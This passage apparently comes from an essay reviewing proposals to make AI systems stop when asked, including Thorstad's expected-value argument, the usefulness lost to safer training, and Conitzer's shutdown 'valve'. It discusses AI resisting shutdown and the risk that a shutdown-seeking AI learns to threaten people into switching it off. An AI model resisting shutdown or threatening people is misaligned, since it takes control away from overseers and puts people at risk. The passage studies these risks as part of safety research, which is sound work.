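He adds that a request to stop gives an AI new information. Suppose an AI expects to do 10 points of good by continuing. If an urgent request convinces it that continuing has a 20% chance of causing 100 points of harm, continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so stopping is better. This works only for an AI that cares about the harm and trusts the person making the request, but such an AI needs no special goal of shutting down.

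Thorstad also worries about the safety tax, meaning the usefulness an AI loses when its designers make it safer. He criticises a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a grid where the agents collect coins, they may pass up a longer run even when it would let them collect many more coins. He doesn't assess shutdown-seeking AI directly, but it too is less useful whenever it quits before finishing its work.

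Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test methods during development and giving other goals to the released AIs, which would then have no tripwire.

Thorstad's argument is less of a problem for Conitzer's valve, which is meant to work even when nobody asks the AI to stop. An AI that obeys every shutdown request gives no protection if people don't notice that it has become dangerous or don't want to give up its benefits. But if ordinary AIs rarely resist shutdown, the valve has a more serious drawback in the new incentive it gives the AI to threaten people. The valve is then worth adding only if its designers can show that the AI would learn to shut itself down through the valve long before it learned to frighten anyone into switching it off.
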